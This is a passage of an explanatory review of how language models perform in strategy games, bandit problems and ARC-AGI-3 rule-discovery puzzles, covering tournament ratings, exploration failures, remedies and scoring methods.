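After the betting, if either player has a pair, both secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff", and one or two chips pass between them, depending on the combination. If Alice has a king, each player may also force a swap of random cards between the two hands. They then compare totals.

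### Five measures of complexity

Shadarevian and colleagues measured each game by having simple programs play it, with no language models involved.

| Measure | What it captures | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| State space | How many situations a player can face | Counted distinct situations over 3,000 randomly played deals, on a logarithmic scale |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on the rest of the deal | Varied the unseen cards, the opponent and the player's own later choices |
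| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison depends on who the opponent is | Varied the opponent and averaged over everything else |
| Information | How much a player's own cards help it plan | Compared a search program with a copy that ignored its own hand when simulating deals |
| Precision | How much it costs to narrowly miss the best action | Compared the best action with its neighbours, such as a slightly larger bet |

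Temporal contingency turns out to matter most for the results. At each decision, the software tries every action under many possible continuations of the deal and splits the variance of the payoff into three parts:

V(total) = V(action) + V(continuation) + V(interaction)

V(action) is large if some actions are better on average. V(continuation) is large if some deals turn out well whatever the player does. V(interaction) is large if an action that is good in one continuation is bad in another. Temporal contingency is V(interaction) ÷ V(total), averaged over the decisions in the game.

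The name is slightly misleading, because a high score can reflect hidden cards as much as a need to think ahead. Suppose a player guesses whether a hidden coin landed heads or tails, and wins or loses one chip. Neither guess is better on average, and neither side of the coin is luckier, so all the variance comes from the interaction between the guess and the coin. The game therefore gets the maximum score of 1, even though it takes no planning.

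### The tournament

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. The prompt contained the rulebook, everything the player was allowed to know and a list of legal actions. Each match was a single deal, and the models did not remember earlier matches or know which model they were facing. The two models played each deal twice, with the same random seed but swapped seats, to cancel out advantages such as Bob's extra information in game 4643. This produced 20,206 pairs of matches, or 40,412 matches in total.

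The ratings come from a regression on the margin in each match:

margin = rating of model *i* − rating of model *j* + noise

The margin is the chips *i* gained minus the chips *j* gained, so winning 3 chips from the opponent counts as 6. The ratings add up to zero. GPT-6 Astra's rating is 3.28 higher than Llama 3.3 70B's, for example, so Astra should win about 1.6 chips a deal from Llama.

| Model | Joined | Rating (chips per game) | 95% interval |
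|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | April–May | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April–May | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April–May | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
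| DeepSeek V3.1 | April–May | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | April–May | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | April–May | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–May | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

Later checks found missing or misleading details in 34 of the 50 rulebooks, such as whether an auction prize was a random card. Both players in a match read the same text, so the errors favoured neither. When the researchers replayed 542 matches with corrected rules, no model moved between the top, middle and bottom groups.

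Gemini 3.1 Pro is clearly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a wide gap between their intervals. But the best spring and autumn models are hard to separate. Astra's lead over GPT-5.4 is well within the margin of error, and across 260 pairs of deals against each other, Astra finished just 0.02 chips ahead. Claude Fable 5.1 only matches the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the recorded settings suggest that Sonnet ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Fable at a lower one.

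So the tournament doesn't show whether the best models kept improving between spring and autumn. Each September model met only three to five opponents, and usually only one in any given game, so the interval around its rating is wide enough to hide a real gain. Ratings of this kind also can't separate two models that both play a game perfectly, because they will break even on average, however much they differ elsewhere.

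### Near-perfect play on the solved games

Shadarevian and colleagues tested how close the models come to perfect play by computing an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games and having ten models play against it. Averaged over both seats, a player can at best break even against an equilibrium player. Five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal (95% interval −0.24 to 0.28). The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips a deal.

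The researchers also scored 66,306 tournament decisions from 24 of these games by regret, which is the number of chips a decision gives up compared with the best available action, assuming both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. The frontier models made zero-regret decisions 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third, while the weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. Astra made them 99.1% of the time overall and at least 98.6% in every third. Only two games in the hardest third were small enough to score, so these numbers describe play on the easier part of the benchmark.

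The models do much better here than in full-size poker, where they still lose to near-perfect play. They do so even though they hardly ever randomise. Always picking the same one of several equally good actions is a frequency mistake, but it doesn't lower their expected score against an equilibrium opponent.

Game 4968 shows the difference between playing correctly and winning chips. It has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players learn who holds the queen. At equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. Both GPT-5.4 and Astra worked this out in their reasoning. GPT-5.4 folded with the queen, which worked well in the tournament because a player who bet nearly always had the king. Astra bluffed with the jack, which against a perfect opponent would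 have done no worse on average than not bluffing. But Llama called every time, and Astra lost six chips with each bluff. Astra's rating on this game was −0.95, though it came first overall.

To estimate how much a model could lose by playing predictably, the researchers gave each model the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium randomises. Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these decisions. An opponent who knew its habits and replied perfectly would gain about 0.02 chips a deal if Astra played everything else at equilibrium. The gain would average 0.06 against the top group and 0.13 against the weakest models. These amounts are small, but they exclude the models' other mistakes and come only from games small enough to solve.

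### Where the models separate

Differences between the models are larger in more complex games. Shadarevian and colleagues identified the hardest games by combining the five measures into one score, with most of the weight on temporal contingency and state space. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips on the eight hardest games, compared with 3.3 on all fifty.

Part of this comes from larger stakes. With each game's margins divided by how much its payoffs vary under random play, the gap was 1.35 times as wide. The combined score is also somewhat circular, because the researchers chose its weights to bring out differences between the models. So they repeated the comparison with the eight games highest in temporal contingency alone, a measure that uses no model results, and still found a gap of 5.2 chips. But with equal weight on all five measures, the gap on the hardest eight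 was only 3.85 chips. Opponent dependence and precision are often higher in small games, where the models differ less.

Even without Llama, which plays very poorly, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings grows from 1.27 chips on all fifty games to 2.74 on the hardest eight. On those eight, the newer model rates higher in both comparisons, with Astra at +1.52 against GPT-5.4 at +1.22, and Fable at +1.10 against Sonnet at +0.72. This would be expected if the easy games made an improvement harder to see, but the intervals overlap in each case. The researchers could not solve the hardest games on one machine, so nobody knows how far even the leader is from perfect play.

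The weakest models mostly lose for simpler reasons. More than half of the gap between them and the top six comes from deals where they hold weak cards, and the mistake that loses them the most is calling a bet with such a hand.

### More thinking, and a look at the opponent's plan

In poker, GPT-5.4 did far better with long reasoning than with none. Shadarevian and colleagues compared four models at low and high effort by having both versions of each model play the same deals against the same opponents.

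| Model | Gain from high effort (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 |

All four gains are positive, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's is statistically significant, and it is based on three games. This is weak evidence of a general benefit, partly because the comparison included only 260 pairs in total.

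Information about the opponent had a clearer effect. The researchers had three models write complete strategies as computer programs, then used these programs as opponents in 20 games. Models earned 0.72 more chips per game when the prompt included the opponent's strategy than when it was hidden (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30).

For five of these games, the best and worst possible replies to each program could be calculated, so the models' results were placed on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the prompt included the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01, which is perfect play within sampling error. When the strategy was hidden, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. Llama scored 0.53 either way. The stronger models can evidently exploit an opponent whose strategy they have read, so their lower scores against hidden strategies seem to come from a lack of information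 about the opponent, since a single deal reveals very little.

The models' written reasoning is consistent with these results. Another language model rated 9,778 samples of it for how much they considered the player's own cards, future play and the opponent. More reasoning about the player's cards was associated with higher winnings in games where those cards mattered most, as was more reasoning about future play in games high in temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with higher winnings, even in games with high opponent dependence. These are correlations, and a model may discuss its cards at length because they are decisive.

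### Does the ranking carry over?

To test whether their ranking on 50 invented games applied to others, Shadarevian and colleagues generated ten more. Before play began, they predicted each model's strength on the new games. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. On ten generated card games without betting, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the original ranking.

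They then used the same software to build six games of other kinds: three card games with new mechanics, a board game with hidden pieces, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. In the market and the negotiation, one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The original ranking had correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 with results on the individual games and 0.95 with the combined result. The general ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, had a correlation of 0.72 with the combined result. After adjustment for LMArena scores, the original ranking's correlation with results on the new games was still 0.90, but with only ten models the interval was very wide, from 0.34 to 1.00.

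Correlations like these are easier to achieve when the field includes models as weak as Llama, which is likely to rank near the bottom on any test. They are weaker evidence of how the top models rank, because results there were uneven. Fable came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

Memorised poker strategy seems unlikely to explain the ranking. If the best models were winning by recognising poker, their lead should be largest in the games most like it. The researchers found that these models' lead was somewhat larger in games less like poker, and that the relationship vanished after they adjusted for the five complexity measures.

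No human played in the tournament, so the results don't show how the models compare with people. They also don't show how well a model adapts to an opponent, which matters in practice, because a model in GenStrat starts every deal with no record of the last one. A player who meets Llama repeatedly can learn that it always calls, and adjust.

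## Learning from noisy rewards in bandit problems

Bandit problems test little besides learning from experience, which GenStrat leaves out. The agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm has an average reward that the agent doesn't know. After each choice, the agent sees the reward from that arm but not what the others would have given.

Researchers again score players by regret, here measured against always choosing the best arm. If the best arm gives 1 point 60% of the time and another gives 1 point 40% of the time, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret, even when that choice earns a point.

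The agent has to balance exploration (trying arms to learn how much reward they give) against exploitation (taking the best arm found so far). Too little exploration can leave it on a poor arm permanently, while too much wastes rounds on arms it already has reason to reject.

### How much exploration is enough

The greedy rule tries each arm once and from then on takes the arm with the highest average reward so far. Suppose there are two arms, and on their first trials A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. The greedy rule will never try B again. A's average can fall, but its first reward keeps it above zero, and B's average stays at zero unless B is tried.

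One trial each is thin evidence, though. Suppose every payout rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule then gives A's rate *a* the probability density 2a, which favours high rates, and B's rate *b* the density 2(1 − b), which favours low ones. For any given *b*, the probability that A's rate is lower is b². The chance that B is the better arm is therefore

P(B is better) = ∫₀¹ 2(1 − b) b² db = 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

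Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores in proportion to this doubt. In each round it draws a random payout rate for each arm from that arm's current probability distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw, so its chance of picking an arm equals the probability that the arm is the best. Here the chance of picking B is 1 in 6. If it picks A next and A fails, that chance rises to 3 in 10, and if A pays again, it drops to 1 in 10.

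The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) uses no randomness. It adds a bonus to each arm's average and takes the arm with the highest total:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here *t* is the round number and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. The bonus shrinks each time the agent tries the arm and grows slowly while the agent tries others, so the agent eventually returns to every arm. In the example, UCB would go back to B in the seventh round even if A had given a reward every time.

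*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that UCB's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The greedy rule's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because some runs get stuck on the worse arm. For example, with two arms that pay 60% and 40% of the time, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better arm fails on its first trial and the worse arm pays on its first. The greedy rule then never tries the better arm again.

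### GPT-4 and the neglected button

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on this kind of problem. In the main test, a model had 100 rounds to choose among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Before each choice, the prompt described the game and gave the results so far.

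The researchers varied five features of the prompt:

- whether the options were buttons to press or advertisements to show;
- whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore;
- whether the history was a raw list or a summary with each button's number of trials and average reward;
- whether the model named one button or gave probabilities for all five;
- whether it could reason in writing first.

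These choices make 32 prompt designs. The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model's words are sampled. GPT-4 was slow and expensive at the time, so they tested it on only some of the designs, mostly with ten runs each.

Total reward was a poor measure of exploration at this scale. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4's median reward over 100 rounds was higher than Thompson sampling's, although in half of its runs GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. The runs that found the best button early kept pressing it and did very well, while Thompson sampling was still trying the others.

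Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted "suffix failures", runs in which the agent never picks the best arm after a certain point, usually halfway. More rounds can't fix such a run, because the agent learns nothing about an arm it never picks. When they extended the basic prompt to 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs were suffix failures, and its rewards were well below those of the standard algorithms. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse in every experiment.

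When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 had the opposite problem. It spread its choices almost evenly to the end and never settled on the better button. The only configuration that avoided both failures combined GPT-4 at temperature 0 with a hint to explore, a summarised history and repeated reminders to reason in writing. The researchers tested it again over 200 rounds, alongside a version that differed only in using the raw history instead of a summary.

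| Player | Runs with a suffix failure | Median reward (0 = a poor button throughout, 1 = the best throughout) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 47% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, raw history | 12% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, summarised history | 3% | 0.54 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.70 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.59 |

Each GPT-4 version had 40 runs, so the two percentages amount to about five failures and one, a difference that could be due to chance. The successful version also earned less than the greedy rule within 200 rounds, and the case for it depends on how it would perform over a longer run. Still, there is solid evidence that these models, which date from 2023, often permanently stopped choosing the best option when they had no help.

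Reasoning models have only partly changed this. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), models that reason before answering explored a two-armed problem as people do, sometimes trying the arm they knew least about and sometimes varying their choice at random. With four arms, they too failed to explore effectively.

### Names that outweigh rewards

Standard algorithms treat arms as numbers, but a language model also processes their names. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much the names matter, using three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 points. The names were either random strings such as "f4tjo5" or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". These words either matched the arms' average rewards or had "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The prompt followed the design that had worked for GPT-4 and included a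 summary of the average rewards.

The table shows regret on a scale from 0 (choosing the best arm in every round) to 1 (choosing the worst arm in every round). The results come from a condition without noise, in which each arm's reward was fixed.

| Player | Random names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
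| UCB (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Choosing at random would give an average regret of 0.5, so two of the models did considerably worse than chance when the names were wrong, even though trying each arm once would have been enough to find the best one. With random names, Qwen3 did about as well as UCB, which means it could explore but failed to do so because of the informative names.

The mistake has some logic. If "Highest" pays 25 and the name is true, the other arms must pay less, and trying them would be a waste. A model cannot tell from the number 25 alone that it is low. Austin and colleagues found that the models explored far more when the three arms paid −25, −50 and −75. Subtracting 100 from every payment does not change which arm is best, but the models evidently treat a negative reward as a reason to try something else.

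A warning that the names might mislead helped slightly, and adding an instruction to explore helped much more. Both usually increased regret when the names were correct. This is a drawback because names in real tasks are mostly informative, and the ability to use them is a good reason to choose a language model over UCB.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the one commercial model in the study, matched UCB in most conditions. The main exception was a clothing-shop task, where the model had to infer from a customer's tastes and climate which garments would sell. Its regret was 0.07 when those inferences were right and 0.56 when they were wrong. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result suggests that a stronger model may avoid being misled by crude labels and still rely on its own plausible guess for too long.

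### Collecting evidence and interpreting it

A poor result in a bandit problem can come from trying the wrong arms or from misreading the results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated these causes with a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked in each round, and then names the biased button. The presses earn nothing, so this is not a standard bandit problem, but it isolates the search for information.

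After each press, the player can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each button is the biased one. A red result from button A raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375. A green result lowers it to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 0.06. The best policy is to always press the available button most likely to be the biased one, which succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study averaged about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

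To find the source of the losses, the researchers replaced each player's final answer with the one Bayes' rule gives for the same evidence. Any remaining loss came from bad sampling, meaning the player had pressed the wrong buttons. Long reasoning cut the losses from bad inference by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but those from bad sampling by only 3.0. Several models with long reasoning matched or beat people at inference. None sampled as well as people did, although in one configuration the difference was not statistically significant.

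Too little reasoning doesn't explain this. At its high setting, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 word fragments of reasoning to choose a button and 2,000 to 5,000 to give its final answer. Reasoning did help GPT-5 with sampling. It pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence when it could not reason at length, and it improved considerably when it could.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested only how models interpret evidence about rewards. They offered 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, sometimes stating the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, and sometimes listing 20 or 100 past payments instead. Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they are told them. In this study, the models read the payment histories but did not choose what to sample.

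When the odds were stated, reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much as an agent that maximises its expected payoff would. Across all conditions, correlations with that agent's choices ranged from 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Replacing the stated odds with histories made little difference to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and somewhat more to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversational models moved much further from maximising, while people moved closer to it.

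Part of this gap may be justified, because a gamble that pays 70% of the time can easily pay 15 times in 20, and anyone who sees only that history should estimate 75%. But the reasoning models faced the same difficulty and changed much less. Comparisons between related open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference. The evidence comes from only three pairs of gambles, chosen to resemble problems on which people are known to fail to maximise.

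Newer models seem to be uneven in the same way. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), five models divided noisy measurements among several options and then chose one of those options. The researchers split each model's shortfall into losses from exploration and losses from the final choice.

| Model | Released | Value of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
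| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |

Exploration accounts for most of the loss in all three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored better than Gemini 2.5 Flash but lost that advantage in its final selection. The experiment probably understates what the newer models can do, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and the prompt did not mention measurement error or that measurements could be repeated.

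### When the better option changes

In ordinary bandit problems, the payout rates stay fixed, so an agent that has found the best arm can stop exploring. In reversal learning, the best arm changes without warning, so the agent has to tell a real change from a run of bad luck.

Suppose one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they occasionally swap. If an agent is 95% sure it has the better option, and we ignore the small chance of a swap during the next few rounds, its confidence should fall to 83% after one loss, 54% after two in a row, and 23% after three. It should therefore switch after the third loss. So a low rate of switching after single losses isn't a mistake in itself, but staying through a long run of losses is.

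*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 on a two-option task of this kind. The payouts depended on which of three hidden states was active. The state changed once the player had done well enough or had taken too long, and the states followed either a fixed cycle or a random order. After a win, all three models repeated their choice almost every time, and the researchers describe the models' adaptation to changes as rigid.

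*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows that an earlier group of models rarely switched choices after a loss. When the sampling settings allowed little randomness, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In one condition, a much higher temperature made Gemini 2.5 switch after 51% of losses, but it also abandoned 32% of the choices that had just been rewarded. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 still collected high total rewards, though below the best possible, so an experimenter who looked only at the totals could easily miss the problem.

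Models can adapt quickly to a change in some tasks. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task with several stimuli, in which a change of context reverses the correct responses. In some sessions, after only one error, both people and models changed their responses to all the stimuli, including those they had not yet seen since the change. In other sessions, both relearned the responses gradually. The results may differ from those in the two-option tasks because an error can be clear evidence of a new context, whereas a missed payment in a noisy task may be due to chance.

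### Remedies and how far they carry

Summarising the history is the simplest remedy, and it saves the model from keeping count. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that it helps less when there are many arms, or when the best arm depends on circumstances, because an average of one or two trials summarises very little. A summary also doesn't stop the arms' names from influencing the model. Qwen3 kept choosing the arm misleadingly named "Highest" even though it was given a summary.

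Another simple option is to add randomness. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes a scaffold that prompts the model to list several possible actions, discards any it has already used in the same situation, and scores the rest by how probable and consistent their wording is under the model. The scaffold then draws one at random. In bandit problems, the draws are scheduled to be nearly even at the start and to increasingly favor the top-scoring action later.

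They tested the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on a bandit problem with 500 rounds. The language-model results are averages of 20 runs.

| Player | Runs with a suffix failure | Best arm chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Greedy rule | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
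| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |

At temperature 0, the figures are consistent with the model picking one arm at the start and keeping it for all 500 rounds. DORA comes close to Thompson sampling, but a high temperature alone removed the suffix failures and most of the excess regret. Because the schedule determines when to explore, the result is weak evidence about the model's own judgement.

A fixed schedule doesn't suit tasks in which the need to explore varies. For text adventures, which belong more with the problem of unknown rules, Gurjar and colleagues let the model decide at each step whether to explore and how widely. Qwen 2.5 7B's score in a set of cooking games rose from 31.4% with a standard prompting method to 45.5%. So varying the amount of exploration can also help in a different kind of task, at least for small models, when the model controls the schedule.

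Training can also teach exploration directly. *EVOLvE* (2024) describes algorithm distillation, in which a model learns from the recorded choices of an optimal bandit algorithm. The records can serve as examples in the prompt or as training data, and Gurjar and colleagues note that training on them gave the larger gains. *EVOLvE* also reports that the skill carried over from the easy bandit problems used to collect the records to harder ones with more arms. This is useful evidence of generalisation, but only between bandit problems.

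Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, first studied Google's Gemma 2 models to find out why language models do poorly on these problems. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions tried only 65% of the arms on average when they wrote out their reasoning, and the 2-billion-parameter version tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action gave low rewards. The largest model mostly avoided this but was still greedy.

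The models' main problem was failing to act on correct reasoning. Their written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, they took the greedy action in 64% of cases. Models showed a similar gap between reasoning and actions in poker and in the simple games studied by Sobotka and colleagues.

The remedy was to train the models on their own reasoning with reinforcement learning, which made the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards more likely. In the bandit problems, the researchers credited each action with its own reward and all later rewards in the run. An action that brings no reward but leads the model to a better arm can therefore still get credit. After training, the models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, but their exploration was still worse than optimal. The experiments covered only bandit problems and tic-tac-toe, so they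 are limited evidence that the training would improve exploration in open-ended work.

A model doesn't strictly need this training for a plain bandit problem. If the options form a short list and the rewards are numbers, ordinary software can run UCB and give the model the option to take, much as ToolPoker uses a solver. Training matters more when the agent has to come up with the options itself, because UCB needs a list of them.

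### Why the trend is unknown

Nobody appears to have run the same bandit test on successive frontier models from 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown whether exploration is improving, or how fast. The closest comparison is *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), which tests four models that are now long out of date (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5) on the same problems with three and five arms. GPT-4 had the lowest regret when the prompt explicitly told it to explore. Models without that instruction often committed early to a poor arm.

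*Reflection-Bench* (2024), a fixed test that newer models could take, includes a two-armed bandit problem in which the rewards reverse in a regular pattern. Every model in the original study, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, failed to recognise the pattern and repeated the same mistakes through all 20 blocks. The problem therefore cannot rank those models, but it would show if a newer one succeeded.

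Combining results from different studies doesn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite matched UCB in most of the semantic bandits, while GPT-4 with a basic prompt abandoned the best arm in most of its long runs. But Gemini was tested with three arms, no noise and a summarised history, and GPT-4 with five noisy arms and its history as a raw list. *Explore or Confirm?* tests models from different generations on the same task, but their reasoning settings differ, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro belong to different price classes. Most studies of remedies used small models, which may not behave like the leading ones.

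Cost may be one reason for the gap. Every round needs a separate call, so 20 runs of 500 rounds take 10,000 calls for one model with one prompt.

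## Games whose rules must be discovered

In a bandit problem, the player knows from the start that it has to find the option with the best average reward. The 135 puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to discover both. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

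### One game, step by step

On each turn the player receives a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and makes one move. Depending on the game, a move can be pressing one of up to five keys, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. A model receives the frame as text. The prompt includes instructions for replying, but its only text about the game is "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

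One of the public games has the deliberately uninformative name s5i5. Its first frame contains coloured shapes with no labels, and nothing marks which cells respond to a click, so the player has to click somewhere and compare the new frame with the old one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes some of the notes that Astra kept while playing. Astra recorded that a click at (59, 11) lengthens the mechanism in colour 14, a click at (39, 4) shortens the one in colour 9, and a click at (49, 18) rotates something.

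A player that knows the controls still has to guess which arrangement wins and plan how to reach it. The only confirmation of a correct guess is that the level number goes up. At the eighth level, Astra wrote down a plan to extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to length 2, and then shorten mechanism 8 to length 1. The plan changes mechanism 8 twice, so Astra must have been considering how the parts affect one another as well as what each control does.

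The first level of every game is an easy tutorial. In another public game, ls20, a player who moves at random has a 1 in 355 chance of completing that level. Later levels combine several rules, and the designers aimed to reject any that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts.

### Hidden rules without chance

Chance plays no part in these games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper never states this outright, but the foundation's methods depend on it. Its software replays recorded games to check that the same moves lead to the same result, and a program that only repeats human players' moves scores 100% on the public set. ARC Prize later described the mechanics as "deterministic". The games therefore test only how models handle hidden information. The hidden information is mostly the rules and the goal, though a game can also track facts that the frame doesn't show.

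When a game involves no chance, each result is much stronger evidence than in a bandit problem. Each candidate rule gives an observation a probability of either 0 or 1, so a single result eliminates every candidate that predicted something else. If there are eight candidates and each test eliminates half of those remaining, three tests are enough to identify the rule. The player never needs to repeat a test to check whether the result was due to luck. The main difficulty is thinking of the right rule to test.

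### How efficiency enters the score

A player with unlimited moves could make progress by trying everything. In a preview contest in 2025, the winning program learnt to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each game allowed up to 96,000 steps. The full benchmark penalises this approach by comparing the number of actions with a human baseline:

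level score = min(1.15, human actions ÷ model actions)²

Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A model that takes twice that many actions gets a quarter of the credit, and its run stops if it reaches five times the baseline. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose people need 10 actions for each level, and a model finishes the first level in 10 actions and the second in 20, then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 10%. The overall score is the average over all games.

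When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best model when the benchmark came out in March 2026 was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%. The human baseline was then the second-best of the ten testers. In April the foundation switched to the median tester, an easier baseline, and its revised table put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Completing only the tutorial at human speed is worth 6.7% in a five-level game, so a model could reach 0.50% by doing that in one of every 13 games and scoring zero in the rest.

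| Model | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March, rescored in April) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness (September) | 62.7% |

Alberto's blog post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, along with 0.43% for GPT-5.5, which was released three months before GPT-5.6. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting and 54.8% at high effort. The lower score is still far ahead of Opus 5's, though the two companies' settings may not be equivalent.

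Some of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, give this some support. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

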